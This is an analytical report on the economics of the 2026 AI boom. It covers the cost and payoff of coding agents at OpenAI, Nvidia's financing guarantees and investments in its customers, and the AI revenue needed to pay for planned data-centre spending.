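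A company whose engineers cost $200,000 a year could not make the same bill pay off this way, because each engineer would have to hand over 26 tasks a day and spend 13 hours explaining and checking them. It could still profit from agents, but it would have to use far fewer of them, choose cheaper models or give them tasks that need little checking. So OpenAI's median bill is a poor guide to what ordinary businesses can afford. If AI raised the productivity of a $100,000 employee by the 1.4% that executives expected over three years, the gain would be worth $1,400 a year, which would buy little more than half a day of agents at OpenAI's rate.

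The choice of task matters just as much. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks, in which they monitor a model while it learns, but at only 25% of coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. If both kinds of task took a person three hours, each monitoring attempt would save nearly 1.9 hours on average, and each coding attempt only 15 minutes, after subtracting the time spent explaining the task and checking the result.

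OpenAI's staff seem to think the agents are worth having. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If this means that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, and each person costs $1 million a year, losing four saves about $16,700 a day. The other six use $14,400 of AI a day, so the net saving is about $2,300. At $500,000 a person, losing four would save only $8,300 a day, well below the cost of the AI. However, the question was hypothetical, and the respondents would not have paid the bill themselves.

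OpenAI also pays less than list price for its own researchers' use. Serving customers seems to have cost it about 57 cents per dollar of list price in 2025. If serving its researchers costs the same share, the real cost is nearer $1,400 a day. But when computing is scarce, OpenAI could sell some of the capacity its researchers use, and the list price is then a fair measure of what it gives up.

### What OpenAI's figures leave out

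OpenAI's figures do not show that agents caused the improvement or that it was worth the money. Between March and October, researchers changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they learned to keep the hardest ones for themselves, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

OpenAI also had no comparison group working without agents. In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI noted that researchers were running more experiments than ever but also had far more compute than in 2025. It used an AI program to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed a human to intervene at least once.

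Even a correct count of hours saved could be a very poor measure of their value. Some of the saved time may go into experiments that produce nothing useful, and researchers complained of agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". But staff also said Codex had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. One idea that makes a model slightly better or cheaper could be worth more than all the hours the agents saved that year.

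The average is also a poor guide to whether the last dollar spent paid off. The first $14 a day almost certainly did, but the median bill had since grown about 170-fold. By August it was doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Researchers who do not pay for their agents have little reason to stop when the next hour of agent time is worth less than it costs.

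METR tried to measure results more directly at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Again, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld much of the most useful evidence from the published version. Still, an AI lab that improves its product nearly twice as fast may well be getting good value from expensive agents.

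However, an insurer or hospital would probably gain less than a lab from the same agents. Lab researchers understand the agents better than anyone and do much of their work in code, which a computer can often test.

### Why national figures may miss the gain

Large gains from AI across all businesses might show up in national productivity, the value of output per hour worked. American businesses outside farming were 2.1% more productive in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average yearly increase since 1947, so it gives no sign of an AI boom.

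Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same agency, which covers growth in that quarter alone, scaled up to a full year. Together, the two figures imply that productivity grew at a rate of only about 1.6% a year in the previous three quarters. The faster growth could be the start of a trend, but quarterly productivity growth varies too much for one good result to be strong evidence of that.

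Buyers could be gaining much more from AI than they spend, and the gain would still be hard to see in these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year by the third quarter. If every dollar of that produced $2 of extra output, and every customer was American, the gain would be $216 billion, or about 0.7% of a US economy of more than $30 trillion. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be easy to confuse with ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Building data centres also adds to output, which makes users' gains even harder to isolate.

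Gains may also arrive late. When a company adopts a new technology, its staff spend time learning it and reorganising their work, and those hours count as work even though they produce nothing to sell. American companies bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Baslandze and colleagues see a similar pattern in their survey. This history makes a delay plausible but doesn't show that a gain is coming, since a technology that never pays off would look the same in its early years.

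Some benefits may never appear in the figures. If an accountant uses AI to answer clients in an hour instead of a day and charges the same fee, clients get a better service, but measured output may not change. A company can also profit from AI without adding to national output. If a shop uses AI to write better advertisements and takes $1 million of sales from a competitor, AI has paid off for the shop, but the country produces no more than before.

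Competition can also erase the gain for businesses that buy AI. In the earlier example, an insurer paid $1,000 a month for an agent that saved it $800. Suppose a better agent saves any insurer that buys it $1,500 a month for the same price. The first insurer to buy it makes an extra $500 a month. Once its competitors have it too, they may all cut their premiums until the extra profit is gone. A survey would then find no increase in insurers' profits, yet any insurer that cancelled the agent would be $500 a month worse off. So spending on AI could last even if it never raises buyers' profits, as long as their costs would be higher without it.

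## How much of the demand does Nvidia finance itself?

Some of the money that pays for Nvidia's chips comes from Nvidia. It buys shares in AI labs, guarantees their rent payments and promises neoclouds a minimum income. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers or backs them with guarantees.

By a rough estimate, Nvidia's investments paid for about a tenth of its sales in the first half of 2026. It has promised much more support for sales in later years, but most of that will cost it money only if its customers run into trouble.

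### Who pays if a customer fails?

An investment is the simplest kind of support. Nvidia pays cash for shares in a lab, and the lab owes it nothing. If the lab fails, Nvidia can lose its whole investment but no more. Kress said on Nvidia's August call that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists another $25 billion of planned investments in labs, "infrastructure financiers" and other private companies. Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027, if the companies met certain conditions.

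A guarantee costs nothing at first. Nvidia signed its largest one in August for the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank, is developing. OpenAI will lease 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years. If it stops paying, Nvidia must cover the rent, up to $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centres become ready, starting in the year to January 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. If the guaranteed rent is spread evenly over the 20 years, it comes to about $5.3 billion a year, and Nvidia could still owe up to $79 billion if OpenAI failed after five years, though a new tenant might cover some of that.

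The guarantee covers only the land, power and empty buildings. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in sales each time a new generation of its equipment fills the site, and OpenAI or its backers still have to find that money. In return, Nvidia gets a site that will use its equipment almost exclusively, which is valuable because OpenAI is designing its own chip.

Nvidia had also guaranteed $3.5 billion of neoclouds' leases by August, bringing its total guarantees to $108.5 billion. The total had reached $118 billion by November, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio limit was still $105 billion, so the other guarantees had nearly quadrupled in three months, to about $13 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees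 by 25 October.

Nvidia also supports neoclouds by promising to pay for part of their capacity whether or not anyone uses it. This helps a neocloud that prefers to rent its chips to many smaller customers, who won't sign the long contracts that banks want. The bank lends against the minimum income this guarantees, and Nvidia gets a share of any rent above it.

Suppose Nvidia guarantees a neocloud $400 million a year in return for a fifth of everything above that. If customers pay $1 billion, Nvidia pays nothing and receives $120 million. If customers pay only $100 million, Nvidia pays the remaining $300 million. Nvidia had made $36 billion of such commitments by late July. It had also signed $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expected to pass on to other companies, and it will owe the rent on any that nobody takes over.

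Kress said of the neocloud deals that "we're not making loans", since independent lenders decide whether to finance each project. That is accurate, but if customers don't rent the capacity, Nvidia's payments will help repay those lenders. She also said Nvidia gets paid twice, once for the chips and again through its share of the rent. In a slump, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and also have to pay for empty capacity.

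Most of the money in the largest plan would come from outside investors. Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. The labs would owe payments to the investors. If a lab failed, the investors would bear the loss, except on any part that Nvidia had guaranteed or invested itself. In August the $500 billion was still a target because the partners had not yet signed final agreements.

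### Half a trillion dollars, counted several ways

Commentators often add these figures together. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America totalled Nvidia's published commitments and got about $500 billion. Tunguz (2026) got $581 billion by including shares Nvidia already owned. Neither total measures how much Nvidia is helping its customers, because more than half of Arya's is orders Nvidia has placed with its own suppliers.

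| Nvidia's commitments, August 2026 | $ billion | What Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---:|---|
| Orders to suppliers | 279 | The price of memory, other parts and factory capacity |
| Guarantees | 108.5 | Rent, if a customer defaults |
| Neocloud minimums and leases to pass on | 56 | Whatever other customers and tenants don't |
| Further investments | 25 | Cash, in exchange for shares |
| Cloud rental, data centres and equipment for its own use | 62 | The full cost |
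| **Total** | **530.5** | |

Only the guarantees, neocloud commitments and investments support customers. They come to about $190 billion, or 36% of the total. The table does not include the $500 billion that Nvidia hopes to raise from others, which is easy to confuse with Arya's $500 billion.

Supplier orders grew fastest. They rose from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) put total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Kress told Arya that Nvidia needed the supplier orders to build the products it expected to sell over the next few years. Nvidia is betting on demand with these orders, but the money goes to memory makers and other suppliers, not to the labs.

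A smaller total is also misleading. In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for neoclouds. Nvidia's guarantees and neocloud commitments came to $164.5 billion in August, so the $170 billion probably includes the Ohio guarantee, which depends on OpenAI paying its rent. Without Ohio, about $65 billion would be left. The comparison with a central bank is still partly fair, since Dina's *Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia was then in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had just failed to sell its shares to the public.

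### A $10 billion round trip

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab immediately spends the money on Nvidia chips. The chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make, in line with its gross margin, and the lab expects them to last five years.

| Invented deal, first year, $ billion | Nvidia | Lab |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash from the sale of shares | −10 | +10 |
| Cash from the sale of chips | +10 | −10 |
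| Cost of making the chips | −2.5 | 0 |
| **Change in cash** | **−2.5** | **0** |
| Revenue | 10 | 0 |
| **Profit before tax** | **7.5** | **−2** |
| **New money from outside customers** | **0** | **0** |

Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of profit, although no AI user has paid Nvidia or the lab anything and Nvidia has $2.5 billion less cash. It has in effect swapped chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for shares that it records on its balance sheet at $10 billion. The lab has the chips and a $2 billion depreciation charge.

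The deal can still turn out well. If the lab uses the chips to earn $3 billion a year from outside customers after its other costs, it takes in $15 billion over five years, compared with the $10 billion the chips cost. If it earns $1 billion a year, it takes in $5 billion, half of what they cost. Nvidia's first-year revenue is the same in both cases.

If the shares become worthless, Nvidia records a $10 billion loss. After subtracting the earlier $7.5 billion profit, it has lost $2.5 billion overall, which is what it spent on making the chips. But Nvidia reports gains and losses on shares separately from its operating profit, so its operating profit from this deal would still be $7.5 billion.

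Nvidia can also record a $10 billion gain before the lab has sold anything, if new investors buy the lab's shares at twice the price Nvidia paid. Nvidia's actual gains on shares were $23.7 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, or 17% of its profit before tax.

While chips are scarce, a deal like this may not increase Nvidia's sales. In 2026 Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash, so the investment affected who got the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. Once the shortage ends, the same deal could lead to a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and outsiders would find it much harder to tell how strong demand was.

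Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of the size of this loop. In the six months to late July, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If all the money it invested had come straight back as chip orders, those orders would have made up 24% of its revenue. But Kress said about 70% of AI venture funding goes on compute, and by Huang's figures Nvidia collects about two thirds of the price of a new data centre. On those assumptions, about $20 billion would have come back, or 11% of revenue.

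Even 11% may be too high for those six months. Some of the shares were in companies that buy few chips, and labs mostly rent compute, so they spend an investment over several years. But some of the money Nvidia invested earlier was probably coming back to Nvidia then. The estimate also leaves out money that others may put into a lab because Nvidia invested in it.

### Profit that had not arrived as cash

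Nvidia's net income for the second quarter was $59.7 billion, but its free cash flow was $21.3 billion. A gap that wide can be a warning sign, because a company that sells to customers who can't pay still reports a profit until it writes off the unpaid bills.

| Nvidia's second quarter, $ billion | |
|---|---:|
| Net income | 59.7 |
| Gains on shares, which brought in no cash | −7.8 |
| Increase in what customers owed | −22.3 |
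| Increase in inventories | −5.8 |
| Increase in prepayments and other assets | −5.5 |
| Other items | +5.8 |
| **Cash from operations** | **24.1** |
| Capital spending | −2.7 |
| **Free cash flow** | **21.3** |

The last line differs slightly from the sum because of rounding.

The increase in what customers owed accounts for more than half of the gap. Unpaid bills were $63.1 billion, or 60 days of sales, compared with 45 days in the previous quarter. At 45 days, customers would have owed roughly $48 billion, so about $15 billion of the $22.3 billion increase came from slower payment and the rest from higher sales.

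This is supplier credit, but not the most worrying kind, because the extra time went to buyers with strong, investment-grade credit ratings. Amazon or Microsoft paying a month late is much less serious than a neocloud being unable to pay. If these buyers pay as agreed, Nvidia will receive the cash in a later quarter. The inventories also have an innocent explanation, since Nvidia was building up stock before it launched Vera Rubin.

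Nvidia was also spending much more than its free cash flow. In the same quarter, it bought $15.8 billion of shares in other companies, returned about $26 billion to its own shareholders, and raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt. The borrowing shows that supporting customers was using up a large part of Nvidia's cash. It doesn't suggest that the company was short of money, because Nvidia could have paid for the investments without borrowing if it had bought back fewer of its own shares.

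Gains on shares added much less to Nvidia's profit in the third quarter than in the second. According to Nvidia's November results, operating profit rose by 22% to $77.5 billion, while net income rose by only 9% to $65.3 billion. Earnings per share were $2.70, including 2 cents from gains on shares and a few smaller items, compared with 24 cents from those items in the second quarter. Nearly all of the third-quarter profit came from Nvidia's ordinary business, although that includes sales to companies it supports.

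The mix of customers also improved slightly. In the second quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew by 13%, while data-centre sales to everyone else, including neoclouds, grew by 25%. In the third quarter, hyperscaler sales grew by 23% and the others by 18%. If Nvidia had been sustaining its growth by supporting weaker customers, one would expect the opposite shift. However, hyperscalers buy some of their chips for the same labs.

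Investors seemed more worried about the guarantees. On 27 July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) covered reports of a far larger deal in Ohio. Gerut reports that, according to Rex Financial investor Birmingham, the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years then rose from 0.40% to 0.82% a year. At those rates, insuring $10 million would have cost $82,000 a year instead of $40,000. Birmingham added that Nvidia's shares lost $250 billion in value.

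The higher price still implies a low risk of default. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, 0.82% a year corresponds to about a 7% chance of default over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. In July, Nvidia had more cash and debt securities ($56.6 billion) than debt ($33.4 billion). The doubling is better evidence that investors disliked the guarantee than that they expected Nvidia to go bankrupt.

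*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that by 21 August Nvidia had cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. Nvidia settled on $105 billion, and *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) relays reports that Kress was responsible for the cut. The cut may be largely a delay, because Nvidia kept an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the same site. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

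### Kress's defence

Kress raised the objection herself in August. She acknowledged the scale of the support and that "some will call this circular financing", but said Nvidia saw it differently. In her view, a shortage of compute was holding the labs back, not technology or customer demand. They were too young to have investment-grade credit or the decades-long contracts needed to secure data centres by themselves, and she said Nvidia was helping them overcome this.

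She also argued that the risk was limited because Nvidia's computing is "fungible and durable", so if one customer no longer needs it, another can use it. The labs that Nvidia expected to support with its balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business the following year. The rest would come from customers with investment-grade credit or companies backed by such a customer. She expected excellent returns on the investments because she thought the labs would become the largest technology companies in history.

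The argument about compute fits 2026, when Anthropic paid high prices for capacity at short notice and the cloud companies' Nvidia chips were all in use. The argument also explains why a lab with plenty of customers might need a guarantee, since a bank that lends for 20 years cares more about the lab's sales in 2040 than about its current waiting list. But Nvidia is then taking on the risk that lenders were unwilling to take without help, and strong demand in 2026 does little to reduce that risk.

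Kress's claim that chips can move to other customers is convincing if only one lab fails. If OpenAI lost half its customers to Anthropic, for example, Anthropic would need more compute and could rent the capacity that OpenAI gave up. Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would lose value, but its shares in Anthropic would probably gain. A new tenant might even take over the Ohio campus quickly, because sites with enough electricity are scarce.

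The argument is much weaker if customers everywhere spend less on AI. Every lab and cloud company would then have spare chips, so a failed lab's chips could be rented to others only at a much lower price. Nvidia's shares in the labs would all fall together. Nvidia might also have to pay both OpenAI's rent in Ohio and the neoclouds' minimum income while orders for new chips dwindled.

Nvidia could probably afford the guarantees even then. Paying the Ohio rent would cost about $5.3 billion a year, or 7% of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. Paying the whole $118 billion at once would take less than five months of operating profit at that rate, although profits would be much lower in a slump.

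The supplier orders could hurt Nvidia more. At a gross margin of 72%, $390 billion of parts would go into about $1.4 trillion of products. Nvidia forecasts that revenue will grow by 75% in fiscal 2028, which implies about $740 billion, so it has ordered enough parts for nearly two years of sales at that rate. It would have to pay for them even if nobody wanted the finished chips, though it might be able to cancel or resell some. The guarantees would make a slump worse, but most of the harm would come from lost chip sales.

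On the November forecast, a quarter of Nvidia's business comes to about $185 billion in fiscal 2028. Sales of that size will go to customers that Nvidia thinks need its help to grow. Nvidia won't necessarily provide all of that money, since the labs also have revenue and other investors.

That share seems to be rising. According to EconoTimes, Kress estimates that the leading labs will account for about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, or roughly $60 billion. If the two percentages are comparable, sales to the labs would triple in a year and provide about 40% of Nvidia's growth.

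The remaining three quarters also depend partly on the labs. When Microsoft buys chips to rent to OpenAI, Kress can count the sale as one to an investment-grade customer. Microsoft will pay Nvidia for those chips even if OpenAI fails, but it would then have spare chips and less reason to order more.

Kress also said the nearly $50 billion invested in labs was a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period, but she did not specify the period. Over the first six months of the fiscal year, Nvidia's purchases of shares in all companies equalled 61% of its free cash flow. That is hard to call a small fraction, though not all of the purchases were in labs and Nvidia sold $7.2 billion of other shares.

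By November Kress was interim chief executive. She told analysts that Nvidia's support applied only when a project's financing, land, power and chips were coming together, and that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies to help, according to Technopolis News. She described this as a clarification, not a change of policy. These conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a data centre that nobody finishes, but not from the risk that the tenant of a finished one stops paying.

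### How telecom suppliers lent to their customers

The usual comparison is with the makers of telephone and internet equipment around 2000. Lucent, the largest American one, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by then. Many of these customers were young companies building networks that banks would not fully finance. Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment and reported the purchases as sales.

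One of them was Winstar, which provided businesses with telephone and internet connections by radio. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Many similar companies failed at about the same time, and Lucent's annual sales fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

Lucent promised $8 billion, about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is a similar share, about 28% of the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027. Each company also supported customers who all depended on a single boom. When the telecom companies failed together, their used equipment came back on the market at very low prices and competed with new products. That equipment was also fungible in Kress's sense, but few remaining buyers needed it.

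However, Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was. Its guarantees amount to less than five months of operating profit, while Lucent's promises exceeded its profit for its best year. Lucent could meet its sales targets only if its borrowers kept buying, but Nvidia had more orders in 2026 than it could fill. Many telecom networks were almost empty, while the labs were using all the compute they could get.

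Nvidia is also taking a different kind of risk from Lucent, which mostly made loans and could at best get its money back with interest. The shares Nvidia buys in its customers could become worth several times what it paid. But if a customer goes bankrupt, a lender can often claim its equipment, while shareholders get paid last, if at all. Nvidia's largest guarantee, which covers OpenAI's rent in Ohio, will also last far longer than a typical equipment loan. It accounts for 89% of everything Nvidia has guaranteed, so good results at dozens of other customers would do little to offset a default.

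## Does the spending depend on much stronger AI in future?

Huang told analysts that AI already makes money and that milestones such as AGI no longer matter. If he is right, the data centres that companies are building should pay off even if models never get much better. The revenue would have to come from today's sales, or from many more people using today's kind of AI for many more tasks.

Today's AI sales are far too small to cover the spending. Wider use of today's AI might pay for the data centres of 2026, but the spending planned for 2027 will probably pay off only if models also improve. They may not have to reach AGI, although the labs that will rent much of the new capacity are aiming for at least that.

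### The revenue that $2.1 trillion requires

Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is fairly solid, since four large technology companies had already announced most of it by early November, but the 2027 figure is a forecast and the companies can still spend less. Their older businesses alone can no longer fund spending on this scale. In June, the research institute Epoch AI projected in *The finances of AI* that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

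At Huang's price of $60 billion a gigawatt, $2.1 trillion would build 35 gigawatts of data centres. Suppose, as in the one-gigawatt example, that two thirds of the money buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings and power systems that last twenty. Epoch AI estimates running costs at $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt. To cover those costs, repay the investment and earn 10% a year on the money not yet repaid, the owners would have to collect about $483 billion a year in rent.

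Customers would have to spend much more than that, because the companies selling AI have costs besides compute. If sellers spend half their revenue on compute, roughly as Anthropic did in mid-2026, AI sales would have to reach about $970 billion a year.

| Life of the equipment | Sellers spend 60 cents per dollar on compute | 50 cents | 40 cents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three years | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,690 |
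| Five years | 810 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Six years | 730 | 870 | 1,090 |

The table gives yearly AI sales in billions of dollars. If equipment lasts three years instead of five, the total rises by almost $400 billion. The total also rises if a lab keeps a bigger margin, because less of each customer's dollar reaches the data centre.

Some of the spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses and Meta's on chips for advertising, will earn its return in other ways. If a quarter of the $2.1 trillion does so, the required sales fall from $970 billion to about $730 billion.

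However, older data centres also have to pay off. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, uses a simpler method to estimate the revenue that one year's data centres must bring in over their lifetimes. He doubles that year's capital spending to allow for a 50% margin, shared between the cloud company and the seller of AI. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) puts the required revenue at $1.5 trillion for 2026 and roughly $3 trillion for everything built since ChatGPT came out. That leaves about $1.5 trillion for the data centres built before 2026, or $300 billion a year over five years.

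| Data centres | Yearly sales needed, $ billion | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Built before 2026 | 300 | 300 |
| Built with 2026 spending | 370 | 670 |
| Built with 2027 spending | 600 | 1,270 |

Estimates of current AI sales vary. In May 2026, *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach) counted $63 billion a year using only the most reliable company figures and $123 billion with looser ones. Sales have grown a lot since then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105 billion by August. It also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion.

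So AI sales would have to grow more than sixfold to cover all three rows of the table. Covering just the data centres built before 2026 would take more than customers were paying in August. If sales stayed at $200 billion, they would be enough to earn a 10% return on about $435 billion of data centres, roughly a fifth of what the hyperscalers plan to spend in two years.

### Earlier estimates of the gap

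Cahn first did this calculation in 2023 and got $200 billion. He got $600 billion in 2024 and $840 billion in 2025. The gap between required and actual revenue has kept widening in dollars, but actual revenue has grown much faster in percentage terms. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $2.1 billion, so the revenue Cahn calculated was needed was about 95 times theirs. By the summer of 2026 it was 14 times. He now sees a clearer way to make money from data centres than he did in 2023, mainly because of AI coding.

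In November 2025, the bank JPMorgan estimated that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investments the bank expected through 2030. That was equivalent to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, according to Tom's Hardware's *$650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10 percent return*. The $970 billion estimated above is about 50% higher and covers only two years of spending. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because JPMorgan may have assumed longer-lived assets or higher profit margins.

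According to *The 12x Bet on AI* (Tunguz, 2026), the hyperscalers were in March spending $12 for every dollar they earned from AI. Tunguz calculated that this revenue had to grow fivefold within five years to justify $575 billion of spending. Planned spending and sales have both grown since then.

### What Anthropic has to pay, and when

Anthropic's contracts give a more concrete test of how much of the spending today's sales could cover. Its $895.4 billion of commitments run over two decades. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the updated prospectus, reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

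If Anthropic's sales stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the first year's compute payments would use up all of its revenue, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could cover the shortfall from its cash for a while. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average $116 billion a year. To keep compute at half of its sales, Anthropic would need revenue of about $230 billion a year, more than three times the third-quarter rate.

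About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still end before they take effect or depend on conditions, such as a partner raising money or finishing a building. Anthropic might owe less if the boom faded. But its customers can leave at any time, so its current sales are not guaranteed to continue.

The company's investors are counting on more growth than its landlords are. In *Anthropic*, written for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to nearly seven times the third-quarter rate.

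### How far could today's AI spread?

Huang's claim is much stronger if today's AI has barely begun to spread. You and Bye think that if models stopped improving, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted them. They write that if the two leading labs pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

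That supports Huang only in part, because the labs would first have to triple their revenue while models were still improving. If models had stopped improving in August 2026, when the labs' revenue was at $105 billion, and the same proportions held, AI would become an industry of about $350 billion. That would pay for the data centres built before 2026 and little else. You and Bye did not make this calculation, and "trillion-dollar" is a round number, so the true figure could easily be twice as high.

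Companies that own chips with a five-year life can't wait indefinitely for sales to grow. AI sales would have to grow by 50% a year to reach $670 billion within three years, enough for everything built through 2026, and by 85% a year to reach $1.27 trillion in that time. Both rates are well below the labs' growth so far. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew by another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026.

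But much of that growth came from better models. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. It reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and then grew more slowly. You and Bye suggest that coding agents set off a similar jump when they became good enough in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If so, the growth of 2026 may be typical of the year after a breakthrough, and it is misleading to treat it as the spread of an existing product.

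This jump appears to be fading. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its actual revenue for July to September works out at $68 billion a year, so sales cannot have risen much in August and September.

### Huang's case for agents

Huang expects the growth to come from agents, because they use far more compute than people using AI directly and can work day and night. He also believed that most AI use had switched from people to agents in the month before the August call.

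Huang's range of 15 to 100 times as much compute was his own estimate, and his picture of Nvidia with 400,000 or 4 million agents was a forecast. The measured evidence shows rising use but is narrower. Amazon's cloud business handled more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all its previous history, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). OpenAI's researchers and the users of its Codex agent also greatly increased their use of AI during the year.

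If Huang's forecast is right, there will be plenty of work for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the best models. At ten agents per employee, the lower of Huang's two figures for Nvidia, that would be enough for only 3 million to 17 million workers.

Those agents would each have to earn between $7,400 and $38,000 a year to bring in $1.27 trillion between them. For an agent that never stopped, that is between 85 cents and $4.40 an hour. These rates are low compared with a human wage, but they would be enough only if the agent had work worth paying for during every hour of the year. Cheaper open-weight models could also do some of the work. Epoch AI estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models. Customers would probably pay much less for each of those agents.

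Huang also infers revenue from compute too quickly. If it costs a lab $10 a month to serve someone who chats with a model, then by Huang's estimate it costs $150 to $1,000 to serve the same person with agents. If the lab spends half its revenue on compute, it has to charge $300 to $2,000 a month. An extra $1.07 trillion a year in revenue would then take about 300 million customers at the lower price or 45 million at the higher one.

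Many businesses expect gains too small to justify even the lower price. Executives expected productivity to rise 1.4% over three years, which is worth about $117 a month for an employee who costs $100,000 a year. Software engineers and researchers may gain far more, but there are fewer of them.

Cheaper computing would make agents affordable to more people, but each customer would then bring in less money, so demand for AI could rise enormously without bringing in enough to pay for the data centres. If Vera Rubin really cuts the cost of a token to one thirty-fifth, the $1,000 of compute would cost $29, and a lab with the same margin would charge $57 instead of $2,000. Raising the extra $1.07 trillion would then take more than 1.5 billion customers, unless each used many more agents.

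A similar effect is already visible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier, so demand for that work had to grow by as much to keep the same chips busy.

### Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve customers

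The labs' use of compute is the best evidence against Huang's view that future milestones don't matter. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and training new models.

| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving users |
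|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which found that research took a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving users. These sources may separate research from serving in different ways, so the fall in Anthropic's serving share is less certain than its large spending on research.

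Little research compute goes into the final training run that produces a finished model. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6%, according to Epoch AI. The rest presumably went on experiments, earlier versions and models that customers never saw. A lab would have little reason to pay for most of this if it expected its next model to be no better than the last.

If Anthropic had become convinced at the start of 2026 that models would never improve again, it could have stopped its research computing and saved up to $6 billion in six months. That would have turned its operating loss of $693 million into a profit of more than $5 billion, provided that it could cancel the compute and its customers stayed. In that sense, Huang is right that AI can be profitable without any further milestone.

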